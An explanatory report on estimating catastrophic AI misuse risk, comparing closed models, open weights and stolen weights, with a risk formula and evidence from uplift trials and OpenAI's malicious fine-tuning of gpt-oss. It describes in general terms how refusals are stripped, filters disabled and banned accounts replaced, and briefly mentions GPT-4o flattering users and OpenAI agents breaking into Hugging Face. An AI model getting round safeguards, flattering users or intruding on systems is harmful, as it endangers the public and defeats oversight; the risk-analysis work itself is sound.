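# Closed-model safeguards and uncontrolled weights in estimates of AI misuse risk

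## Closed models, open weights and stolen weights

Catastrophic AI misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause mass death or comparable damage, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid. To estimate how likely it is, one has to ask early on how attackers would get access to a capable model. Attackers who don't have the model's weights would have to go through a company, which can refuse requests, monitor customers and close their accounts. The company can do none of this if attackers have the weights and run a copy on their own machines.

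### What weights are and what their holder can do

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model can answer questions usefully. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts their count in the billions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights this money produces are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can copy them.

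*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what someone who holds a model's weights can do besides query it: train it further for another purpose, merge it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to tools so that it acts as an agent, alter or remove its safety features, and pass the result on. None of this requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

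Someone who has a model's files still needs the hardware and expertise to use them. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, needs at least 217 gigabytes according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report that calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such demands will concentrate misuse of the very largest open models among well-resourced actors. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which has a stake in the matter. The framework also describes how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the altered version for people without that skill to download. Those people still need hardware, although Bengio and colleagues note that they can run downloaded weights on rented cloud machines as well as on their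 own.

### From a company's service to a free download

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a partner's, while anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Each category covers several arrangements, which are listed in the table below, adapted from Bengio and colleagues.

| Form of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
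| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests to the model from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model with further training, on the company's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, training code and data | Also study how the developer trained the model | BLOOM (BigScience) |

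Open-weight models are often loosely called "open source", although the developer usually doesn't release the training code or data. This makes little difference to misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and change the model. Licence terms that forbid harmful use also matter little, because although they restrain businesses, they probably wouldn't restrain someone planning a mass killing.

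The table covers what users get but leaves out vetting, which determines who gets access. A developer can limit a hosted model to a few vetted laboratories, or let approved users download the weights under conditions. Toh and Jain criticize the usual debate over open and closed models for conflating who gets access with what they get. They want regulators to sort models into tiers, with free downloads for modest systems made for teaching and no public download for the most capable ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues for tiers, and for withholding any model that its developer cannot release safely.

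Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because, according to KIberblick, the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Vetted security partners then evaluated it for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and on 28 August Z.ai released the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. After that, the vetting no longer restricted who could use the model.

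### Where each safeguard operates

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sorts safeguards against misuse into those inside the model, those in the software around it, and those in a company's procedures for giving people access. This distinction matters for estimates of misuse because only the safeguards inside the model are copied along with its weights.

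Refusal training is the main safeguard built into a model's weights. After most of the training is done, the developer trains the model further to decline harmful requests. This changes the weights, so every copy refuses as the original does. Tse and colleagues even call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. But anyone who can change the weights can undo refusal training, and the UK institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes the removal as quick and cheap.

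A developer can also keep hazardous material out of the training data. The model then contains less of that information, so it can reveal less even when it does not refuse a request. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences available for open weights, but they acknowledge that someone who finds the missing information elsewhere can give it to the model and ask for help with it.

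Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out, and block what looks dangerous. When the model runs on a company's servers, users can only get past the filters by fooling them. A developer can publish filters together with open weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. Filters published this way still guard against accidents and against people who never try to get past them, but an estimate of catastrophic misuse is mostly about people who do try.

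Monitoring means searching the company's traffic for signs of abuse, including patterns that no single request would reveal. It works only if the traffic passes through the company's machines. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues can offer only indirect signals, such as abuse on comparable closed services or altered versions that appear on public sites, and they concede that these do not fully make up for the lack of direct monitoring.

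Identity checks and account bans both depend on customers needing the company's permission to use the model. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned the accounts and reported them, which it could do because Claude runs on a system it oversees. But banned users may be able to return. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Financial Times, describes underground markets that sell access to leading AI models at discounts of up to 97 per cent, where some sellers promise a new account if the company blocks the first. A buyer on such a market avoids the identity check and may be able to replace a banned account. The refusals, filters and monitoring still apply to that buyer, so a stolen account is a much smaller loss of control than stolen weights.

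As a last resort, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it. When an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published the same year. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw it.

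Closed models can also be misused. Clever prompts get past their refusals, and researchers have removed those refusals using a company's own fine-tuning service. Toh and Jain answer that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke access, but this requires the provider to be monitoring for it. Keeping a model closed gives a company the means to control its use, but how much misuse the company then stops has to be measured.

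### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release once others have copies. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone stored or uploaded elsewhere. The UK institute adds that stopping downloads can slow the spread, and that a developer can try to make a harmful model obsolete by offering a safer replacement. Ordinary users may well switch, but an attacker who prefers the harmful version has no reason to.

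A company that hosts a model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but each holder of downloaded weights decides whether to install the new version. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, when it announced GLM-5.3, admitted it would not be able to control how people modified the weights once they were public.

So before release, the developer has to judge both the model as it is and what it could become with further training. Tse and colleagues ask for an assessment of the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights this way. If that judgement is wrong, the only remaining defences are those that don't involve the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

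The permanence of open weights worries risk assessors, but it is also part of why people value them. An organisation can run an open model on its own premises without sending confidential data to anyone, and researchers can examine the inside of a model in ways that a company's interface does not allow. Developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the guardrails on leading American models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of the attackers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which did not sign, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier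 to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely, CBS News reports. Bengio and colleagues allow that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, and the dispute is about the strongest models.

### Four ways past the developer's control

Weights are uncontrolled when the developer cannot monitor or stop the people who hold them. They can become uncontrolled through a release, a leak or a theft. A model's capability can also spread while its weights stay with the developer.

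An open-weight release is deliberate and public. Anyone, well-meaning or malicious, can download the model from the day it is released. The developer can prepare by testing how harmful others could make the model and by choosing the training data with release in mind.

In a leak, someone with legitimate access to the weights, such as an employee or partner, lets them out. The files may end up on a public site or with a few people, and the developer does not choose when they get out or who receives them.

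Outsiders can steal a model's weights by breaking in, sometimes with help from an insider. Closed models are on average more capable than openly released ones, and Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights might come without any of the mitigations that apply to an open release. They also report that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft. The risk of misuse depends heavily on who steals the weights. A government that stole a leading model would have good reasons to keep it to itself. If it did, the developer would have lost control of the weights, but a terrorist group, for example, would still not have access to them.

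In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, without taking the stronger model's weights. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* summarises an advisory in which American security agencies accused China-based companies of doing this on an industrial scale. A company that trains a model this way owns it and decides what safeguards to give it and whether to publish its weights.

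Catastrophic misuse could follow from the open release of a model's weights, their theft, or the failure of safeguards on a closed model. These routes differ in how many people they reach and how soon. Open release reaches the most people, but it does not necessarily account for most of the risk. If the safeguards on closed models stop nearly every serious attacker, the risk comes mainly from weights that have been released or stolen. If determined attackers already get most of what they want from closed models, a release adds less risk. A theft changes little if an equally capable model is free to download, but it could change a great deal if the stolen model is far more capable than any public one and reaches people who mean to use it.

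## Setting up an estimate that separates the routes to a model

Finding out which route contributes most to misuse risk requires an estimate that separates closed access from uncontrolled weights. There is no standard method for making one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the state of the art, even though the European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks companies to use it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from three quantities that risk analysts in other industries also use: how often people try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. Separating the routes requires two more quantities, which are how much of the danger gets past a company's safeguards and how long the company keeps control of the weights.

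### Choosing the harm, the period and the attackers

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that new laws in California and New York set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) studies a far larger event, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus that starts an epidemic and kills perhaps 2.5 million people. Events that meet the legal definition are probably much more common, so it makes little sense to compare two estimates without knowing their thresholds.

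Total yearly damage is a poor proxy for the number of catastrophes. Using their own illustrative values, Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. Almost three quarters of this came from phishing, business fraud and ordinary malware, where each loss is far too small to be a catastrophe.

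The estimate also depends on the period it covers. If openly released models catch up with a closed model after one year, an estimate for the first year covers no time when uncontrolled weights offer the same capability, so release looks harmless. A five-year estimate covers four years in which they do. The period should start when the capability first appears in a closed model and run well past the expected release.

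*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends combining lists of actors, targets and types of attack, then dropping implausible combinations such as hobbyist hackers against well-guarded defence targets. Its example lists give 560 combinations before pruning. Actors matter most for separating the routes to a model, because the same event can end the developer's control over one group's use of the model but not another's.

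| Actor group | Access while the developer keeps control | When the weights become uncontrolled for this group |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novices | An ordinary account and published tricks for getting past refusals | When they can run a version that someone else has stripped of safeguards |
| Skilled small groups | Several accounts and their own attacks on the safeguards | When they can download the weights and alter them |
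| Criminal organisations | Bought or hijacked accounts | When they can download, buy or steal the weights |
| States | Front companies posing as customers | When they can download the weights or their hackers steal them |
| Insiders at the developer | Direct access, possibly without the public service's filters | When they copy the weights out of the company |

Developers' descriptions of attackers are often too vague to fill in such a table. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected them from the safety policies of twelve companies. One company, Magic, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and some don't describe an attacker at all. Zhang recommends that, before testing a model, developers specify the attacker's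 technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

### Deriving the formula

Take one group that makes A serious attempts a year. Without the model, each attempt has some chance of success, and unrestricted use of the model raises that chance by d. Unrestricted use therefore adds A × d catastrophes a year. While the developer controls access, its safeguards prevent part of this. If s is the share of the added risk that still gets through, which one could call the leak-through share, then the model adds A × d × s catastrophes a year. Adding up the years of both kinds gives

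expected added catastrophes = A × d × (s × years under control + years uncontrolled).

Doing this for each group and adding the results gives the expected number of catastrophes. When that number is small, it almost equals the probability of at least one catastrophe, so 0.01 means a chance of about 1%.

The term in brackets converts the whole period into years of unrestricted use. With a leak-through share of 10%, one year under the developer's control and four uncontrolled years count as 4.1 years of unrestricted use. With a share of 100%, they count as five, because the developer's control has no effect.

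Release and theft both affect the estimate through the number of years under control. The release lag, L, is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one. The theft rate, h, is the yearly rate at which someone steals the weights and they reach the group in question. If theft is equally likely at any moment and the lag is no longer than the whole period, the expected time under control is (1 − e^(−hL)) / h. With a lag of one year and a theft rate of 0.1 a year, this is about 0.95 years, so the possibility of theft shortens the expected period of control by about two and a half weeks.

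### Evidence for each term

Serious attempts at mass killing are too rare for anyone to count A directly, so Righetti estimated it from case studies, comparisons with other crimes and expert judgement. He assumed that about 20 million people have a relevant bachelor's degree in science or engineering and that 0.03 per million of them would try to make a virus in a given year. For the roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, he assumed a rate of 0.3 per million. If people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed, these rates imply 0.6 attempts a year by the graduates and 0.045 by the biologists.

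Controlled trials that compare people working with and without the model can supply evidence for d. In Righetti's scenario, a future AI system raises the share of graduates who could make a virus in the laboratory from 1% to 11%, and the share of biologists from 20% to 40%. The biologists gain more per attempt, but the graduates try so much more often that they account for 0.06 extra viruses a year, compared with 0.009 for the biologists. To cause a catastrophe, the attacker must also avoid arrest, and Righetti gives a released virus only a one-in-five chance of starting an epidemic, so d for the whole attack is much smaller than the gain in the laboratory.

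Estimating the leak-through share, s, requires tests of the safeguards. According to Anterola and colleagues, these would have to measure how many attackers get access, how much capability they keep after filtering, how much work they can put through the service, and how often monitoring misses them. Their scale sets ordinary public access at 1 and open weights at 2, so halving their values gives s as defined here. Ordinary public access then has a share of 0.5, and a filtered service has roughly 0.2 to 0.3. For a service open only to vetted customers, the share runs from 0.0005 for low-skilled attackers to 0.045 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. Anterola and colleagues guessed all of these values rather than measuring them, but the ninetyfold gap between low-skilled attackers and states under the same form of access is a good reason to estimate s separately for each group.

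One can estimate the years from past release dates and from how well developers protect their weights. Since none of these inputs is precise, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks experts for a most likely value and a range for each, then computes the total many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The range of results can be very wide. Righetti's central estimate for his AI scenario is a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic, with a range from 0.15% to 13%.

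### Attackers take the easiest route

Adding up the risks from each route would overstate the total, because an attacker needs only one. Anterola and colleagues handle a similar problem for hackers who can enter a network through either phishing or a software flaw. If each method works 30% of the time, independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 51%, whereas adding them gives 60%. The overlap is larger for routes to a model, since someone who already has a capable model gains little from a second one that can do the same things.

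Suppose unrestricted use of a closed model would add four percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and safeguards reduce that gain to a quarter, or one point. If an open-weight model adds two points, the attacker will use it instead and gain two points, not the sum of three. When the closed model refuses a request, the misuse moves to the open-weight model and is not prevented.

This affects two of the terms. Uncontrolled time starts when the weights of the first comparable model get out, whoever built it, so the years under control can end even if a developer guards its own weights perfectly. The term s depends on the most permissive closed service with the capability, because attackers can leave a strict provider for a lax one. Developers have acknowledged that they depend on each other's safeguards. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind as writing that its safety framework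 will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

An attacker refused by one model can rarely replace it fully with another. The alternative may be weaker or need hardware that a novice doesn't have, and some attackers will give up or get caught while looking for it. The estimate should therefore credit a refusal with the difference between the model that refused and the best one the attacker can still reach. This difference is closely related to marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing tools already allow.

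### What the formula leaves out

The number of attempts probably does not stay fixed when access improves. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses the analyst Holden Karnofsky's argument that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. An AI system could give the skills to people who have only the intent, and some who would never have started might then try. Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate at which graduates make an attempt. Their extra viruses then come to about 0.13 a year instead of 0.06, so a fixed A would miss more than half of the increase. The remedy is to calculate attempts multiplied by chance of success separately with and without the model, and take the difference.

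Other work suggests that attempts and success rise together. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and found that AI increased the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success of those attempts and the damage caused, with no single factor dominating. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it likely or probable that AI-assisted planning will raise both the rate and the success of attempts at catastrophic terrorism, and a realistic possibility that it will make the attacks more severe.

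The formula omits severity, so it treats an epidemic that kills 100,000 people the same as one that kills ten million. Righetti's range for a single epidemic includes both figures. To get expected deaths, we must multiply the formula's result by the harm per success, which may also grow with capability. In Righetti's model, an AI system that also helps discover new viruses raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year.

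Defences can improve during the period, which lowers d. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model may be tolerable in a society with good DNA screening and network security but intolerable in one without them. Anterola and colleagues left defensive uses of AI out of their main estimate. When they assumed that defenders could cancel half of the added phishing, fraud and ordinary malware, the total dropped from $68 billion to $43 billion. An estimate can account for such changes by giving d a separate value for each year, although it is hard to know how quickly defenders will catch up.

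### Misuse by those who control a model

A government that trains its own model can use it without refusals from the first day, so for that government s is 1 in every year and the bracket equals the whole period, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic said its primary concern was authoritarian governments using powerful models for military superiority or repression, and that it was irrelevant whether those models have open weights. It suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Its second concern was misuse by outsiders for cyber or biological attacks, where it thought open weights were potentially riskier. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in claiming that open weights are riskier for misuse by outsiders, but its point about governments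 holds regardless of who makes it.

A developer that misuses its own model is in much the same position, because it decides which safeguards apply inside the company. Anterola and colleagues put the risk from a model that never leaves the company at nearly zero for all their attacker groups. They allow for a rogue insider or theft, but not for a company whose leaders set out to do harm.

This gives advocates of open weights a serious argument. If only a few companies and governments hold the best models, everyone else depends on their restraint. Tse and colleagues say one benefit of open release is that it spreads the capacity to develop and govern AI beyond a small set of powerful countries and laboratories. Open release protects people most when the released models are nearly as good as those the leading companies and governments use, and when people who might resist an abuse can afford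 to run them. It helps much less against a government that holds a better model in reserve or has far more computing power.

Keeping weights closed might therefore lower the risk from outsiders and raise the risk from those who control them. An estimate should list these two risks separately. Subtracting one from the other would require knowing how often governments and companies attempt such abuses, and there is even less evidence on that than there is for terrorists.

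### Errors to look for in a finished estimate

Double counting is easiest to spot by removing one route and recalculating. If the total falls by that route's full share even though attackers could have switched to another, the estimate has added the routes together. An estimate that uses Anterola and colleagues' values for s and adds a separate theft rate also counts some thefts twice, because their measure of exposure includes leakage. Taking d from a trial in which the model's refusals still worked and then multiplying by s makes the risk look too small, because it deducts the effect of the refusals twice.

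An estimate built on one average attacker uses a single value each for A, d and s. Suppose novices make nine attempts in a year, each with an added chance of 0.1 percentage points and a leak-through share of 5%, and a skilled group makes one, with 2 percentage points and 50%. Calculated separately, these attempts add about 0.0105 catastrophes a year under safeguards. Using the averages for all ten attempts gives 0.0028, nearly four times too low, because the skilled group both gains more from the model and is better able to get past its safeguards. Murray and colleagues found no uniform pattern in whether AI helps weaker or stronger attackers more, so a general rule can't correct for this error.

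An estimate that treats closed models as safe, either by counting no risk from the years under control or by leaving closed models out, sets s at zero. That value needs evidence like any other. Anterola and colleagues calculated that safeguards would have to cut the risk to about 1.5% of its level under ordinary public access to bring the added damage in their cybercrime example below a billion dollars a year. They stress that their calculation does not show that any existing service achieves this.

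## Measuring what a model without safeguards adds to an attack

Nobody can measure the added chance d directly, because that would mean letting people try to make weapons with and without the model. Researchers instead test the model alone on fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks, and run controlled trials in which people do a harmless version of the work with and without the model. Some developers also run malicious fine-tuning tests, in which they train their own model towards harm before release to find out how dangerous others could make it.

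| Evidence | What it compares | What one still has to assume to get d |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model's answers with those of experts | Attackers can use the answers and manage everything else the attack needs |
| Controlled trial | People who have the model with people who don't | The harmless task resembles the attack, and the participants resemble attackers |
| Malicious fine-tuning test | The most dangerous version the developer could make with other models | Attackers can't do better, and someone knows how much the other models add |

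### What a benchmark score can tell

Benchmarks cost little to run, and developers can rerun them on every new model. The scores are alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a virology benchmark on which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems.

Estimating d from such a score is hard. Experts write the questions in technical language, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Benchmarks also leave out the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

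A low score can be more informative than a high one, because a model that can't solve the separate pieces of a problem probably can't help much with the whole. But this only holds if the testers got the model to do its best, which they call elicitation. A model also scores low if it refuses to answer or lacks a tool that an attacker would give it. James Zhang, who wrote the taxonomy of attackers described earlier, quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger telling Canada's parliament that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

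### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to deal with this problem by training the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It wanted to know whether attackers could bring the model up to the level labelled High in its safety policy. In biology, a model is at that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

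The team imagined a skilled attacker who had good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team first made a version of the model that almost never refused requests and kept its general ability. It then trained one copy further on biology material with access to a web browser, and another on puzzles from hacking competitions.

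For comparison, the team used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High, and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from the closed model by tricking it.

The largest change came on a set of long questions about making biological threats. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the maliciously trained version scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. It did worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model scored below the expert median of 42% on a test built from published procedures. On a test built from unpublished procedures, none reached 36.4%, the threshold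 for the top fifth of experts.

The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. In the model card, which used a slightly different version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on that test too, so the one-point lead probably means little. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran further tests and found that the trained model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

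The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The trained model scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the puzzle scores, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries might suit someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early, so a better general model could overcome them without any training in hacking.

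OpenAI concluded that even the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss was below its High capability threshold, and that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what open models could already do. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same malicious training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. They also warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases that each add a little could together reach a dangerous level.

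### What the reviewers questioned

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI did not ask them to repeat the malicious training, citing the resources it would have taken.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and was mostly satisfied with how OpenAI handled the six most urgent. Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published criteria for deciding when a model reaches the High threshold. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not disclose them or its reasoning. This weakens the comparison with o3, since outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on most tests but cannot check how close o3 was to the threshold. By METR's account,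 o3 had already beaten experts on three of the four biology tests, so where it stood relative to the threshold depended heavily on the fourth, which was built from published procedures.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days. It did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request, and says the edit did not change its conclusions.

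A malicious fine-tuning test ranks the worst version of a model against other models. Estimating d also requires trials with people to measure how much those other models help an attacker.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without filters on dangerous answers, so the trial comes closer to measuring d than a trial of an ordinary public service would. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

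Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. For d, the difference between chances, an interval calculated from the same counts runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to about seven points better.

The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It provides good evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but little evidence about a moderate one.

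Other results from the trial are weak evidence of a moderate effect. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

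The participants' records suggest why AI did not help more. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices could not recognise these errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because many laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains in a study without laboratory work. Their 57 participants, all novices in biology, worked on questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, some for as long as 13 hours on one task. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each typically did one task, either with AI or with only the internet.

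Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5. On the virology benchmark, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts scored 22.2%, also without AI and with at most half an hour per question. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

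The study has weaknesses. Only part of the assignment to conditions was random, and the ten participants without a scientific background supplied many of the answers. AI also made no clear difference on one task, a long virology design problem for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants without AI scored 58.2% on it, and those with AI scored 53.4%. This suggests that AI helps novices partly by finding the right source, which matters less to an attacker who already has it.

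On several benchmarks, the models scored higher alone than novices who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. People who had learned to rely on the models for tasks the models did well would have gained more, so the measured effect is probably smaller than the effect for practised users.

### How both results can be true

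The two studies measured different parts of the work. Answering a hard question about a laboratory problem requires knowledge, which a model can supply in text. Completing the work also requires practice, judgement and getting through many steps without a serious mistake. The gap between the studies can't be due to one having far better models, because both used models from about mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

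The effect on d is easiest to see by dividing an attack into stages, all of which the attacker must get through. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the chances of passing each stage without the model, and r₁, r₂ and so on the chances with it, each counted among attackers who got that far. Then

d = (r₁ × r₂ × … ) − (q₁ × q₂ × … ).

Suppose the model raises an attacker's chance of making a workable plan from 5% to 17%, and the chance of carrying out the laboratory work is 6% either way. The chance of passing both stages more than triples, from 0.3% to about 1%, but d is only 0.7 percentage points because the laboratory work still stops most attackers. For someone with a 50% chance of completing the laboratory work, d would be 6 percentage points. These numbers are only an illustration, since a benchmark score is not the chance of making a workable plan, but they show why a model can matter much more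 to a person with laboratory skills than to a novice. Both trials recruited novices, so they do not measure d for the trained biologists in Righetti's estimate.

Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, so tests on a computer resemble the real attack more closely than they do for attacks that need a laboratory. However, the puzzles used as tests have no defenders who might notice the intruder.

### Putting a number on d

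The laboratory trial gives a rough value for novices using models from mid-2025. Using a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimate that participants with AI were 1.32 times as likely to complete the three core tasks as those without it, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of participants without AI succeeded, this is a gain of about two percentage points, with a range from a loss of two to a gain of nine. Righetti, who is also a senior author of this trial, gave a released virus a one-in-five chance of starting an epidemic. On that assumption, the central estimate of the gain for the whole attack is about 0.4 percentage points.

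Even this may be too high, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Righetti's own estimate assumed that only 1% of science graduates could make a virus without AI. At that rate, the same ratio adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success in the laboratory and about 0.06 points to the chance that the whole attack succeeds, before counting the chance of arrest. A trial's ratio is therefore misleading when quoted without the starting chance it multiplies.

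Participants in the trial's AI group could use o3, and the maliciously trained gpt-oss scored at or below o3 on nearly every test. So gpt-oss probably adds no more to a novice's chances than the models in the trial did. It may add less, because it cannot process images and 60% of the AI group uploaded images for the models to analyse.

Forecasts can help check how much laboratory success affects the risk of an outbreak. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median respondent had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. After respondents learned the actual result, their median forecast of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecast covered only outbreaks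 causing at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents for their forecast if a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%. This hypothetical fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled the expected risk, which fits the idea that other stages also limit attackers. But these forecasts don't measure d directly, because they include laboratory accidents and any change in the number of people who attempt an attack.

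### Newer models and common mistakes

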